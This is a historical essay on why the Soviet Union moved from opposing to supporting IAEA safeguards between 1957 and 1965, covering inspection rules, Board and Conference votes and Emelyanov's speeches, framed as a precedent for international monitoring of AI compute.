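# The Soviet turn toward IAEA safeguards in the early 1960s, and what it implies for monitoring AI compute

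## The atomic agency, its inspections and the states that had to agree

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna that promotes the civil use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civil plant and material to military use. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Seventy states signed its founding treaty, the Statute, on 26 October 1956, and the treaty entered into force on 29 July 1957. The agency's checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, reporting and inspection meant to detect diversion, the movement of safeguarded material or equipment from peaceful to military use.

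Until 1962 the Soviet Union attacked the agency's inspections as a tool of the West. In June 1963 it voted to extend them to large reactors, and by 1965 it backed a full set of rules. The reasons for that turn and its effect on the agency matter again because an international body that monitored AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) would need support from two rival powers, the United States and China.

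### How a civil reactor makes plutonium

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which make up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Each split releases two or three neutrons. One of them has to split another uranium-235 atom to keep the chain reaction going, and uranium-238 atoms absorb some of the others. Within days, most of these atoms turn into plutonium-239, which can serve as the core of a bomb. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium.

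A reactor's heat output gives a fair estimate of how much plutonium it has made. Splitting about 1.05 g of uranium-235 yields one megawatt of heat for one day, or 1 MW(th)-day. In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, roughly 0.85 atoms of plutonium remain for every atom split, which gives the usual rule of thumb of 0.9 g of plutonium per MW(th)-day. In the 1970s the IAEA adopted 8 kg as its "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

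A reactor's yearly plutonium output is then 0.9 g × its heat in megawatts × 365 days. A 10 MW(th) reactor would produce about 3.3 kg a year, less than half the amount needed for a weapon. A 100 MW(th) reactor would produce about 33 kg, enough for four weapons.

| Reactor heat output | Plutonium in a year at full power | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 3 MW(th) | 1.0 kg | about 8 years |
| 10 MW(th) | 3.3 kg | about 2.4 years |
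| 25 MW(th) | 8.2 kg | just under a year |
| 100 MW(th) | 32.9 kg | about 3 months |

These figures are upper limits, because no reactor runs at full power all year and enriched fuel, which contains less uranium-238, makes less plutonium for the same heat. In a research reactor that burns very highly enriched uranium, the fuel is a greater worry than the plutonium.

The IAEA's first safeguards rules, in *The Agency's Safeguards* (INFCIRC/26, 1961), covered reactors below 100 MW(th), the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. Some of these reactors were large enough to matter for weapons. By the arithmetic above, one just under the limit could make a weapon's worth of plutonium every three months. A steam plant turns a quarter to a third of its heat into electricity, so 100 MW(th) corresponds to about 30 megawatts of electric power, the size of a prototype. Every commercial-size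 power station was larger, and the agency had no agreed procedures for inspecting those stations or reprocessing plants.

The limit was already in the draft annexed to the IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960). Experts from seven states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, produced that draft in eleven meetings in February 1960. They justified the limit by saying that the procedures met the needs they expected in the immediate future and that the agency would write others as needed. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) records that the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, approved the extension to larger reactors on 26 February 1964.

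### What the inspectors did

Safeguards under INFCIRC/26 began when a state submitted the design of a plant to the agency. The agency examined the design to satisfy itself that the plant would not further a military purpose and that inspectors could do their work there. The state and the agency then agreed on a system of records. The state had to keep operating records of how the plant had run and accounting records of the nuclear material, both for at least two years.

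The state used these records to compile regular reports on the use of the plant and on the receipt, issue and location of material. It had 48 hours to notify the agency of an accident that might involve loss or damage, or of material missing beyond the plant's normal losses. It had to give two weeks' notice of a transfer that would change the quantity of safeguarded material in the country.

During visits, inspectors audited the records against the reports, measured and sampled the material, and checked the operator's instruments. As in a stock-take, what was there before, plus what came in, less what went out, should equal what the inspector finds. A gap larger than the plant's usual losses needs an explanation and can lead to a special inspection. An inspector who knows how a reactor has run can also estimate how much plutonium its fuel should contain, so the operating records matter as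 much as the accounts.

Small quantities were exempt from most of these rules. The IAEA attached no safeguards to the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it supplied if the state's stock of such material for declared peaceful use was 200 g or less. For stocks above 200 g and up to 1,000 g, it asked for one routine report a year and made no routine visits. It also exempted reactors under 3 MW(th), up to a total of 6 MW(th) in any one state. At the rate used above, reactors totalling 6 MW(th) would make about 2 kg of plutonium a year, so a state would need four years to reach 8 kg. Even in exempt reactors, plutonium bred from safeguarded fuel remained subject to the rules on material. The Soviet, Czechoslovak and Indian experts had argued in 1960 that nobody could fix such limits in advance for all cases.

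These measures could reveal a diversion but could not stop one. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, by the consultancy Stieff Research and Development, notes that the agency has no police powers and that its Statute does not provide for a search for secret plants. Finding such plants remained the job of national intelligence services.

### What the Statute allowed

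The legal basis for inspection is Article XII of the Statute, which the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958) reproduces in full. The article provides for design review, records and reports, and gives the agency some authority over the reprocessing of used fuel. Inspectors are to have "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded items, as far as they need it to account for the material and check compliance. The agency consults the state before designating inspectors, and the state may have its own officials accompany them if this causes no delay.

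*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), by two American officials and scholars who had worked on the negotiations, called these inspection powers unprecedented and expected difficulty when the agency used them. In practice the agency wrote narrower rules. Stieff Research and Development noted that even INFCIRC/26 did not repeat the Statute's sweeping right of access.

Those powers applied only to certain plants. Safeguards were compulsory where a state received help through the agency. Under Article XI, every agreement for an agency project had to include a promise against military use and an acceptance of the relevant safeguards. Elsewhere, safeguards applied only on request. The parties to a supply agreement could ask the agency to inspect what one had sold to the other, or a state could volunteer any of its own activities. Bechhoefer and Stein stressed that ratifying the Statute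 did not in itself subject a state to inspection. Fischer, a former negotiator of the Statute and senior IAEA official, wrote in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the safeguards were designed chiefly for individual plants or supplies of fuel.

A country could therefore have one reactor under inspection and another, which it had built itself, that was not inspected. India did this. According to Stieff Research and Development, the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from plants that the IAEA did not safeguard.

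India had also led the opposition when states negotiated the text. Its delegates objected to the accounting of natural uranium and to the agency's proposed control over plutonium produced in reactors, which they saw as a lasting hold on other countries' economic life. Safeguards took up about half of the debates at the 1956 conference. The compromise let a state keep, under inspection, the plutonium it could use in research or in reactors already built or under construction. To prevent idle stockpiles, the state had to deposit any excess with the agency, which would return it on request for the same uses.

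If inspectors found a breach, they reported it to the Director General, the head of the staff, who passed the report to the Board. The Board would call on the state to correct the breach and would inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board could also cut off assistance and demand the return of material, though Bechhoefer and Stein observed that recovery would depend on the offending state's cooperation. Any further coercion was up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members held a veto.

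### Who decided

The Board of Governors, which had 23 members, made most decisions. The outgoing Board chose 13 of them, mainly for their nuclear technology or uranium production, with some attention to geography. The General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, elected the other ten. The formula gave effectively permanent seats to the five most advanced nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

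The Conference approved the budget and could discuss anything within the Statute, but on most other matters it could only make recommendations, though Bechhoefer and Stein expected these to carry great weight with the Board. The legal scholar Willrich recounts that the Board provisionally approved the revised safeguards rules, INFCIRC/66, in February 1965 and sent them to the Conference, which took note of them in September. The Board then put them into effect at once.

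Neither body gave any state a veto. The Board decided the budget by a two-thirds majority and nearly everything else by a simple majority. The Soviet Union had one of the 23 votes and, together with its allies, a handful, so a Western majority could pass safeguards rules over Soviet objections. Even the Statute could have entered into force without Soviet ratification, since it needed only 18 ratifications, including any three of the five leading nuclear states.

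A vote at the IAEA could not create work for its inspectors, because states first had to accept agency projects or ask for safeguards. When the Soviet Union denounced the safeguards system as an American instrument, it gave governments a ready argument for refusing. The Soviet Union was also a nuclear supplier with its own aid programme, so buyers who disliked the IAEA's terms might hope for easier ones from Moscow.

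### Why Moscow linked inspection with Western control

The suspicion predated the agency. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would hold a monopoly on uranium and thorium mining, own the nuclear material, build and run the plants, and have wide powers of inspection. The United States would give up its bombs once other countries had pledged not to make any and had accepted adequate controls. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

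The Soviet government was working on its own bomb, and the plan would have meant foreign ownership of its nuclear industry and foreign inspectors on its soil. The United Nations, where the United States and its allies could outvote the Soviet Union, would have controlled the penalties. The Soviet government proposed instead that the United States eliminate its weapons before any discussion of controls. It declined to endorse the plan in the Security Council in December 1946, and the negotiations had petered out by 1948.

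Soviet diplomats at first raised a similar objection to Eisenhower's agency. They argued that every power reactor makes plutonium, so spreading reactors would spread the means to make bombs, and safeguards could not prevent this without a ban on the weapons themselves. During the talks of 1955 and 1956 they dropped the objection and accepted the Statute with what Bechhoefer and Stein called "vague warnings" about sovereignty. The two Americans described this as a complete about-face, "on the surface at least". They guessed that technical talks on safeguards in Geneva in August 1955 had helped, and thought the United States and the Soviet Union might share an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states.

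The Statute was also much easier for Moscow to accept than Baruch's scheme. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the main producers of fissionable material, including the United States and the Soviet Union, would not ask the agency for help in the foreseeable future, and a state that did not ask for help did not have to accept inspection. The agency would inspect the countries that received assistance. This was third-party inspection, meaning inspection of states other than the powers whose agreement sustains the rules. Baruch had proposed mutual inspection, which rivals accept on their own territory.

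Roehrlich found in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* that many developing countries, as recipients, warned against "atomic colonialism", while American and Soviet negotiators at times understood each other strikingly well. Any power could take up the developing countries' complaint, and Moscow supported India and others in resisting safeguards even as it signed the IAEA Statute.

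According to the IAEA, the United States offered to place four of its own reactors under the agency's safeguards, including a power plant then under construction at Piqua, Ohio. The offer was voluntary and did not affect the American weapons programme.

### Bilateral safeguards and EURATOM

A country that wanted a reactor could sign an agreement directly with a supplier instead of going through the IAEA, and the supplier's own inspectors would check the plant. Such bilateral safeguards gave American inspectors substantially the same access that IAEA inspectors would have under the agency's Statute. Bechhoefer and Stein cited, for example, the United States' 1956 agreement with France. They thought some buyers might prefer international inspectors to American ones, but the agency had no role in a bilateral deal unless both parties asked it to take over.

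Suppliers also had reason to watch one another, since a seller with strict terms could lose business to one with lax terms. In July 1956 the Soviet government suggested that discussion of uniform safeguards for bilateral agreements could wait until states had ratified the Statute. In August the United States proposed early staff talks with the Soviet Union on the subject, and said that Britain, Canada and France were interested in joining.

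The other competitor was a regional body, the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM). Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it, and it began work in 1958 with its own inspectorate. In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) found that states in both the regional negotiations and those over the Baruch Plan set aside controls they thought desirable in order to protect their economic and political sovereignty.

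In 1958 the United States agreed to supply EURATOM with reactors and fuel, and to let the community inspect them itself. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe at a time when the agency badly needed industrial states to accept its safeguards. It also weakened the American case elsewhere, because Washington was asking India and other buyers to admit international inspectors while excusing its closest allies. And it left the inspection of West Germany's nuclear industry to a body that West Germany belonged to, which particularly concerned Moscow.

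## Soviet speeches and votes in Vienna, 1957 to 1965

The Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle when it signed the Statute in 1956. The agency opened in Vienna the following year, and until 1962 Soviet delegates nearly always argued for delay when someone proposed putting inspection into practice. The table lists the main decisions. Where a vote has three figures, they are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

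| Date | Body | Question | Vote | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Board | Whether to shelve a safeguards division | Rejected, 17 to 6 | For shelving it |
| January 1959 | Board | Uranium, with safeguards, for Japan's JRR-3 reactor | 16–2–4 | Against safeguards |
| April 1960 | Board | Provisional approval of the first rules | 16 in favour | Did not vote |
| September 1960 | Conference | The first rules | 43–19–2 | Against |
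| January 1961 | Board | Final approval of the first rules (INFCIRC/26) | Approved, total unpublished | Against |
| February 1963 | Group of experts from eight states | Draft extension to large reactors | Agreed by a majority | Unpublished |
| June 1963 | Board | Provisional approval of the extension | Approved, total unpublished | For, on Fischer's account |
| September 1963 | Conference | The extension | 57–4–6 | Unpublished |
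| February 1965 | Board | Provisional approval of the revised rules (INFCIRC/66) | 22–0–2 | For |
| September 1965 | Conference | The revised rules | Unanimous | For |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. The General Conference published its debates and vote totals, but usually not how each state voted. The Board met in private, so its vote figures come from diplomats' telegrams and later histories. The lack of public Board records matters most for June 1963, because the agency's public papers do not show what the Soviet governor did.

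### Opposition in the Board and the Conference, 1958 to 1961

The first dispute was over whether to hire safeguards staff before the agency had anything to inspect. In June 1958 the Board voted 17 to 6 against shelving a planned safeguards division in the agency's secretariat. The Soviet Union was among the six that voted to shelve it.

The agency's safeguards work began when Japan asked for about three tonnes of natural uranium to fuel JRR-3, a research reactor it was building. The 10 MW(th) reactor was too small to make enough plutonium for a bomb in a year, but the agency still had to decide what conditions to attach to its help, and it had no general rules to apply. In January 1959 the Board settled the terms for this one case by 16 votes to 2, with four abstentions.

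The Board considered general rules in April 1960. An American telegram from Vienna to the State Department (1960) records 16 votes for provisional approval, with the Soviet bloc, India, Ceylon and the United Arab Republic (Egypt, then in union with Syria) not taking part. The Board then agreed, by 19 votes to 1, to send the rules to the Conference. The telegram lists only India, Ceylon and the United Arab Republic as not taking part in this second vote, so the Soviet bloc seems to have voted to send the rules on. A plausible reason is that the Conference included many more of the states that expected help from the agency and disliked its conditions.

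In September a committee of the Conference considered two rival resolutions, according to the IAEA's *Agency Safeguards* (1960). Fifteen states, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, sponsored a text that took note of the rules and let the Board put them into effect. Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, India and Indonesia sponsored the other. No member of the Soviet bloc sponsored either. The committee voted 39 to 18 against taking the Asian text first, approved the Western one by 44 to 14 with five abstentions, and then decided by 35 to 21 not to vote on the Asian text. The approved resolution called for a general review of the rules after two years.

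The full Conference adopted that resolution on 30 September by 43 votes to 19, with two abstentions. Eight communist delegations usually acted together: the Soviet Union, the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics (which had seats of their own), Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Albania was a ninth communist delegation, so at least ten of the votes against came from other states. The Soviet Union was the most powerful opponent of safeguards, but other states would have opposed them even without Soviet support.

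The Board gave the rules their final approval as INFCIRC/26 in January 1961.

### Emelyanov's case against safeguards, September 1962

Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist who represented the Soviet Union at the IAEA, made the fullest public statement of the Soviet case on 19 September 1962, in a speech that takes up ten pages of the agency's *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1962). He told the Conference that after five years the agency was not keeping pace with its problems. He blamed the leading Western countries, which he said were not honestly trying to carry out the aims of the Statute.

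Emelyanov's main charge was that the West had reversed the agency's priorities. Under the Statute, he said, the agency's main job was to promote the civil use of atomic energy and control was secondary, but the United States had spent five years persuading everyone that control came first. He compared this to a shop that hangs a ram's head at the door and sells dog meat. As evidence, he cited hearings held by a US congressional committee the month before. By his account, the spokesman for the US Atomic Energy Commission had called safeguards the agency's most important activity, and the State Department's representative had called them the only important part of its future programme.

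He then argued that the rules were premature. The Board had adopted them without any practical need and against the wishes of about a third of the members, and in two years they had not been applied. Over three years the agency had acted as intermediary in only six supplies of material or equipment, and in three of them the Board had already released the recipients from safeguards. He said the review due in 1962 was not on the agenda because there was nothing to review.

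Emelyanov said that where the rules did affect scientific work, they hindered it. Norway had started up NORA, a very low-power experimental reactor, with some help from the agency. Its physicists needed to remove and rearrange fuel elements to make measurements. Emelyanov said that the agreed document required the Board's approval for this, so the scientists had to stop and wait for the Board to meet.

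His last complaint on the subject was about the Board's decision in February 1962 to place four reactors in the United States under the agency's safeguards. He called the decision senseless and blamed it on American pressure. He objected that the agency would pay for the inspections from its regular budget, so every member state would be contributing to the inspection of American reactors.

Emelyanov also set out in the speech what Moscow preferred. The Soviet Union had nuclear agreements with 14 countries and had helped to build 25 installations abroad, including ten reactors. The recipients included China, the United Arab Republic and most of Eastern Europe. All this went on outside the agency, and Emelyanov said that "life was passing the Agency by". The eight communist delegations proposed that the agency provide six medical centres, six physics laboratories and 300 fellowships for developing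 countries, and offered to carry out a third of the programme. Emelyanov accepted "strict international control" only as part of general and complete disarmament. The Soviet Union had taken a similar position sixteen years earlier, when its answer to the Baruch Plan tied inspection to the removal of American weapons.

### Which of the complaints had substance

He was half right about the agency's purpose. Article II of the Statute sets two objectives, which are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure as far as possible that the agency's help serves no military purpose. The article lists promotion first but doesn't make control secondary. American policy was also less settled than he suggested. He probably had in mind a U.S. congressional hearing held when the agency was almost five years old. The opening statement at that hearing treated the agency's role in safeguards as a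 question the United States had yet to decide.

He had better evidence for saying that the rules had got ahead of the agency's work. Canada, which supported safeguards, told the same meeting that the agency had carried out its first three inspections in 1962. Those inspections narrowly disprove the claim that the rules had not been applied, but Canada agreed that the agency had too little experience for a full review. His figure for the opposition was also about right, since 19 of the 64 states that voted or abstained in 1960 is 30 per cent.

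There were still reasons to adopt the rules at that point. According to the 1960 resolution, states applying for help ought to know in advance what safeguards they would have to accept, which Japan could not have known in 1959. Canada and Japan also expected to agree soon that the agency would take over the safeguards in their bilateral agreement, which would add to its work.

The NORA complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had applied the rules. If it was accurate, the procedure was clumsy, since a reactor of such low power makes almost no plutonium. But the Board had already dealt with such cases. The Polish delegate, Billig, said that at its latest meetings it had withdrawn safeguards from installations in Japan, Finland and Norway. He took this as proof that the whole system was artificial, but the withdrawals are at least as consistent with the rules working as written,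 because INFCIRC/26 exempted small reactors and small quantities of material. The episode also does not seem to have turned Norway's nuclear scientists against inspection. Five months later Gunnar Randers, who ran the country's atomic energy institute, chaired the group that drafted the extension to large reactors.

Finland, which had used the system, gave the fairest assessment of how it worked. It had obtained enriched uranium through the agency from American and Soviet suppliers. In 1963 its delegate said that safeguards had caused no difficulty, but he credited sensible inspectors rather than the rules, and he wanted a complete revision "solely on a technical basis".

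Emelyanov's accounting was right about the American reactors, but he omitted that the United States paid the largest share of the budget he was defending. He also described all four as research reactors, when one was the power plant at Piqua. Inspecting a few civil plants could not limit American weapons, because the United States already had a large arsenal and other reactors to supply it. The inspections did give the inspectors practice, and they gave Washington an answer to the charge that it asked other countries to accept inspections it refused for itself.

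Some of Emelyanov's complaints about the new and overly elaborate rules had merit. They were reasons to simplify the rules and widen the exemptions, but not reasons for the agency to stop. Nothing in them suggests that nine months later he would support safeguards on much larger plants.

### What the experts did in February 1963 and the Board in June

In February 1963 a working group of experts met in Vienna to consider the Director General's proposals for reactors of 100 MW(th) or more. The IAEA lists the group's members as Randers, who chaired it, and experts from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. A majority agreed on a draft, but the group had no power to adopt it. The agency did not say who was in the minority.

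The February meeting does not show when the Soviet position changed. Five of the eight experts came from Norway, Brazil, France, Britain and the United States, enough for a majority even if the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Indian experts had all dissented. Soviet participation is also weak evidence of a change, because a Soviet expert had helped to draft the first rules in February 1960, and the Soviet governor declined to vote on them two months later.

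In June the Board provisionally approved the extension and sent it to the Conference. It also scheduled a review of the whole system for 1964. At the same meetings it approved an agreement for the agency to take over safeguards under the bilateral deal between the United States and Japan. This was the first transfer of its kind, and several governors called it a breakthrough. It also made it harder for Emelyanov to maintain his complaint that the agency had rules but no work.

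According to Fischer, Emelyanov told the Board at that June meeting that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. In September 1962 he had cited an American official's nearly identical statement as evidence of bad faith. This had not always been the Soviet position in public, although Emelyanov had been less hostile in private talks as early as 1959.

Fischer was well placed to know what the agency's governors said. A later account in the IAEA's bulletin also dates the Soviet decision to 1963 and says the decision brought full Eastern-bloc support, but this account may not be independent of Fischer. The agency's 1963 announcement does not mention a change in the Soviet position or give a vote count. The evidence that the Soviets voted in favour therefore comes mainly from Fischer, with some indirect support from the September Conference figures.

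The extension was short, applying most of INFCIRC/26 to large reactors and adding a few provisions. One covered reactors that were not themselves under safeguards but burned some safeguarded fuel. The agency would safeguard a share of the plutonium equal to the safeguarded fuel's share of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If that share exceeded 0.3, the agency would safeguard all the plutonium.

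A reactor of 500 MW(th), for instance, could make up to 164 kg of plutonium a year. If safeguarded fuel supplied 20 per cent of the fissionable isotopes, the agency would safeguard about 33 kg of that plutonium. At 31 per cent, it would safeguard all 164 kg, enough for about twenty weapons. The rule made it harder for an operator to escape inspection by mixing fuel from different suppliers.

Inspection also became more intrusive. A large reactor would require up to twelve routine reports a year, plus up to four construction progress reports if the agency asked for them. The agency would calculate the number of inspections by extending the scale for small reactors upwards. If the result was more than twelve a year, inspectors would have access "at all times", a phrase from the Statute that INFCIRC/26 had left out. In 1962 Emelyanov had complained that Norwegian physicists needed the Board's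 approval to rearrange the fuel of a tiny reactor, but his government now supported continuous access to power stations.

### The Conference of September 1963

Emelyanov spoke again in public on 26 September 1963 but did not repeat his June statement. His speech takes up 52 paragraphs of the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963), and none of them mentions the agency's safeguards. A form of the word appears once, in the Statute's phrase "safeguarded world-wide disarmament". In the last paragraph, he only wished the Conference success and offered cooperation in a spirit of mutual respect.

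He opened with the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had signed in Moscow in August. He called it the first agreement between East and West on one of mankind's most vital problems and said it had created a better atmosphere for the agency. He also spoke warmly of a visit by American scientists and of a cooperation agreement that the Soviet Union and the United States had concluded in May.

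Most of the rest of the speech was complaint. He said the agency gave the impression of neglecting its "main function", which he again defined as promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy. He named the new long-term programme as useful work of the past year but left out the extension of safeguards. Three months earlier he had reportedly called safeguards the agency's most important task, but before the full membership he was still using the language of 1962.

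Emelyanov's longest argument concerned Article XIV of the Statute, on finance. States paid for technical assistance through voluntary contributions, and in June the Board had proposed an amendment to move this assistance into the budget that all members had to fund. Emelyanov pointed out that the proposal had received only 12 of the Board's 23 votes. He objected that a majority could then raise every member's bill without limit, and that the agency was not spending the money it already had, since more than 64 per cent of the voluntary contributions for 1962 were unspent at the end of that year. He said the Soviet Union would not pay "one cent" of the compulsory charge if the amendment passed.

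This time the United Arab Republic objected to safeguards. Its delegate, Tohamy, said the extension would create "a fictitious feeling of security" and would not limit the major powers' ability to make weapons. He asked the Conference to postpone it until the 1964 review. Soviet delegates had used similar arguments for years, and the United Arab Republic had stood aside with them in the Board vote of April 1960. It also had close nuclear ties with the Soviet Union, whose scientists were working at its research centre in Cairo. The Soviet delegate spoke directly after Tohamy but did not support him.

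The extension would directly affect Tohamy's government, which was choosing a site for a nuclear power plant of 150 to 200 megawatts of electricity. That output implies a reactor of at least 450 MW(th), which the old rules did not cover. Yet Pakistan, which was planning two nuclear power stations, counted the extension among the year's achievements. Its delegate, Usmani, wanted the agency to inspect more. He complained that its safeguards did not cover the reactors of advanced European states, and that the United States and Britain had agreed to transfer large quantities of plutonium to France without informing the agency.

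The proposal then went to a committee, whose report is the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguard System* (1963). Seventeen states sponsored the resolution, none of them from the Soviet bloc. India had proposed two amendments to the Board's procedures, and withdrew its request for a debate on them once the sponsors agreed to mention them in the resolution. The final resolution, the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguards System* (1963), invited the Board to take the Indian proposals into account before putting the extension into effect. The committee approved it by 51 votes to 3, with three abstentions, and the full Conference adopted it on 30 September by 57 votes to 4, with six abstentions.

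These totals do not show how each delegation voted, but only six delegations in the committee voted no or abstained. The Soviet group numbered eight, so at least two of its members must have voted yes or stayed out of the vote. The other votes that afternoon make it unlikely that the group was absent. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1964), the next item, the scale of members' contributions, drew eight votes against, and the regular budget drew nine, as one would expect if the Soviet group voted together on money. The extension drew only four votes against, so the group cannot have voted together against safeguards.

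Votes against safeguards fell from 19 in 1960 to 4 in 1963, and Moscow's change explains only part of that drop. The Soviet group and Albania could account for at most nine of the fifteen votes. At least six had been cast by other countries, and the concession to India may have helped win some of them over.

### What Soviet support changed in the revised rules

The review that the Board had promised for 1964 produced INFCIRC/66, the revised rules of 1965. The votes on it differed plainly from those of 1960. The Board provisionally approved the text in February 1965 by 22 votes to none, with two abstentions. (An amendment to the Statute had by then enlarged the Board from 23 members to 25.) The IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965) records that the Conference committee approved it in September by 54 votes to 1, again with two abstentions. Later accounts describe the adoption by the full Conference as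 unanimous.

The wording of the resolutions changed too. In 1960 and 1963 the Conference had only taken note of the rules. In 1965 it noted them "with satisfaction" and welcomed the general principles for carrying out the agency's inspections. Nine states sponsored the resolution, including Argentina, Brazil and Japan. The Soviet Union voted for the revised rules but again did not sponsor the resolution.

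Several of the new principles addressed complaints that Emelyanov and others had made. The agency had to avoid hampering a state's economic or technological development, and it had to protect commercial secrets. It could not ask a state to stop building or operating a reactor unless the Board expressly decided that it should. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union proposed any of these principles, because the committee's report does not record who proposed what, and India and other recipients had pressed similar points since 1956. Industrial states that expected inspectors in their own power stations also wanted the same protection.

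Soviet support let the drafters write broader rules. INFCIRC/26 had covered only small reactors and left the rest for later, in the face of opposition from nearly a third of the Conference. In 1964 and 1965 the drafters could replace it and its addendum with a single text that covered reactors of any size and allowed the Board to add other kinds of plant in further annexes. They could also take up safeguards on equipment, which the Board had singled out for special attention in the review. A supplier could sell a state a reactor without fuel, so rules that followed only the fuel would have left a gap.

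Soviet support made it easier for the agency to write good rules and took away an argument that reluctant buyers had used, but it did not extend the rules' legal reach or oblige any state to admit an inspector. Under the 1965 resolution, a provision became binding only when a safeguards agreement containing it entered into force.

### Motive

The public record places the change between 19 September 1962, when Emelyanov attacked safeguards, and June 1963, when, according to Fischer, he praised them. The Cuban missile crisis took place in that interval, in October 1962. The three powers signed the test ban treaty in August 1963, after the Board had met, so it cannot have caused the June vote, even if Emelyanov's speech that September gave that impression. The treaty may have come out of the same improvement in relations.

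Relations inside the agency had begun to improve even before the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Billig, the Polish delegate, noted "a certain easing of tension" in its internal affairs over the previous months. But in the same speech he dismissed safeguards as artificial and untimely, so better relations were not yet enough to change the Soviet group's position.

In 1963 the Soviet Union fought the West as hard as before over Article XIV, which covers the budget, and the Conference postponed the amendment and asked the Board to keep studying the question. If the Soviet Union had simply wanted to please Washington, it could easily have given way on the budget. That it conceded only on safeguards suggests it had come to see some particular value in inspection. The votes would also fit a bargain in which it supported safeguards in exchange for delay on the budget, but the published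 papers contain no evidence of one.

On Fischer's account, Emelyanov claimed that Moscow had always held its new position, which suggests that the government wanted to change course without explaining why. He could have given a more innocent explanation, that circumstances had changed since he called the rules premature. By June 1963 the agency was taking over its first bilateral agreement, and several developing countries were planning power reactors.

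His silence in September has several possible explanations. He may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with the United Arab Republic and other friendly states that still disliked inspection. He had also denounced safeguards from the same platform a year earlier. Or the new policy may have mattered less to Moscow than its governor suggested in June. The speech is poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, because he was addressing some seventy delegations, many from countries the Soviet Union was courting.

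The votes are weak evidence for a different reason. They committed the Soviet Union to very little, because the rules applied only to states that received help or volunteered for inspection, and it did neither. Its vote for the extension in 1963 showed that it was willing to see inspectors in other countries' power stations, but not whether it would ever admit them to its own.

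## What diplomats recorded in private before the change

Emelyanov attacked safeguards at the Conference in September 1962, and nine months later his government voted to extend them. But as early as 1959 he had privately told two Western scientists that the Soviet Union accepted the principle of control. Declassified American and British papers suggest that the 1963 change had less to do with that principle than with which plants inspectors should visit.

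### The first contacts, June to September 1959

In Vienna in June 1959, Emelyanov met Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the US government, and John Hall of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American civil and military atomic work. The two Americans suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union build a reactor together. In September Emelyanov travelled to the United States with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and called on the commission's chairman, John McCone. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records plans for visits, exchanges of information and a written agreement, but no discussion of safeguards.

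Emelyanov told McCone that the agency discussed nothing of importance. "Life is passing the Agency by", he said, a phrase he used again at the Conference in 1962. He evidently meant it. McCone said that the situation troubled him too, but that he thought the agency had done useful work in education.

The two men also agreed to leave out plants that produced plutonium and uranium-235. These belonged to the military programmes, so neither side would show or discuss them. Emelyanov offered visits to power stations, laboratories, a uranium mine and the nuclear icebreaker *Lenin*.

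Even visits of this kind caused friction. Admiral Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, went aboard the *Lenin* that summer. His hosts at first kept him away from the reactors, and American reporters filed stories about it before he was let in to see them. Emelyanov had refused to show the ship at all to his "good friend" Randers, the Norwegian who would soon chair the agency's expert groups on safeguards.

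### What Emelyanov told Cockcroft and Rabi

In late October Emelyanov went to New York for a meeting of the agency's Scientific Advisory Committee. On 29 October and 1 November he discussed safeguards with Rabi and Sir John Cockcroft, a British physicist who had led his country's atomic research. The British Embassy in Washington (1959) sent Cockcroft's record of the talks to the State Department on 14 December.

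According to Cockcroft, Emelyanov said the Soviet Union accepted control to keep plutonium made from agency-supplied material out of military use. It had accepted the Statute's provisions on control and would help work out a system. He thought the Soviet delegate who had spoken against control that September had opposed the particular system proposed, not the principle of control.

He disliked the agency's draft rules and promised detailed comments once his staff had examined them. He objected, among other things, that the draft used a criterion based on critical size (the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction), although the responsible staff had no access to the secret data on it. He was also strongly hostile to one member of the agency's staff.

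The State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960) also criticizes the agency's April 1959 draft, describing it as long, complex and in parts unacceptable to several governments, including the American one. That September, the Board provisionally approved a much shorter statement of principles and asked the staff to write accompanying procedures.

Emelyanov wanted the agency to decide case by case. He said that if it supplied a laboratory with 100 g of plutonium, it should apply a standard audit and hold the laboratory accountable. This was stricter than the rules the Board later adopted, which exempted stocks this small. Cockcroft asked whether a procedure settled in one case would apply automatically to similar cases. Emelyanov replied that circumstances would usually differ, for instance because several laboratories in one country might hold plutonium.

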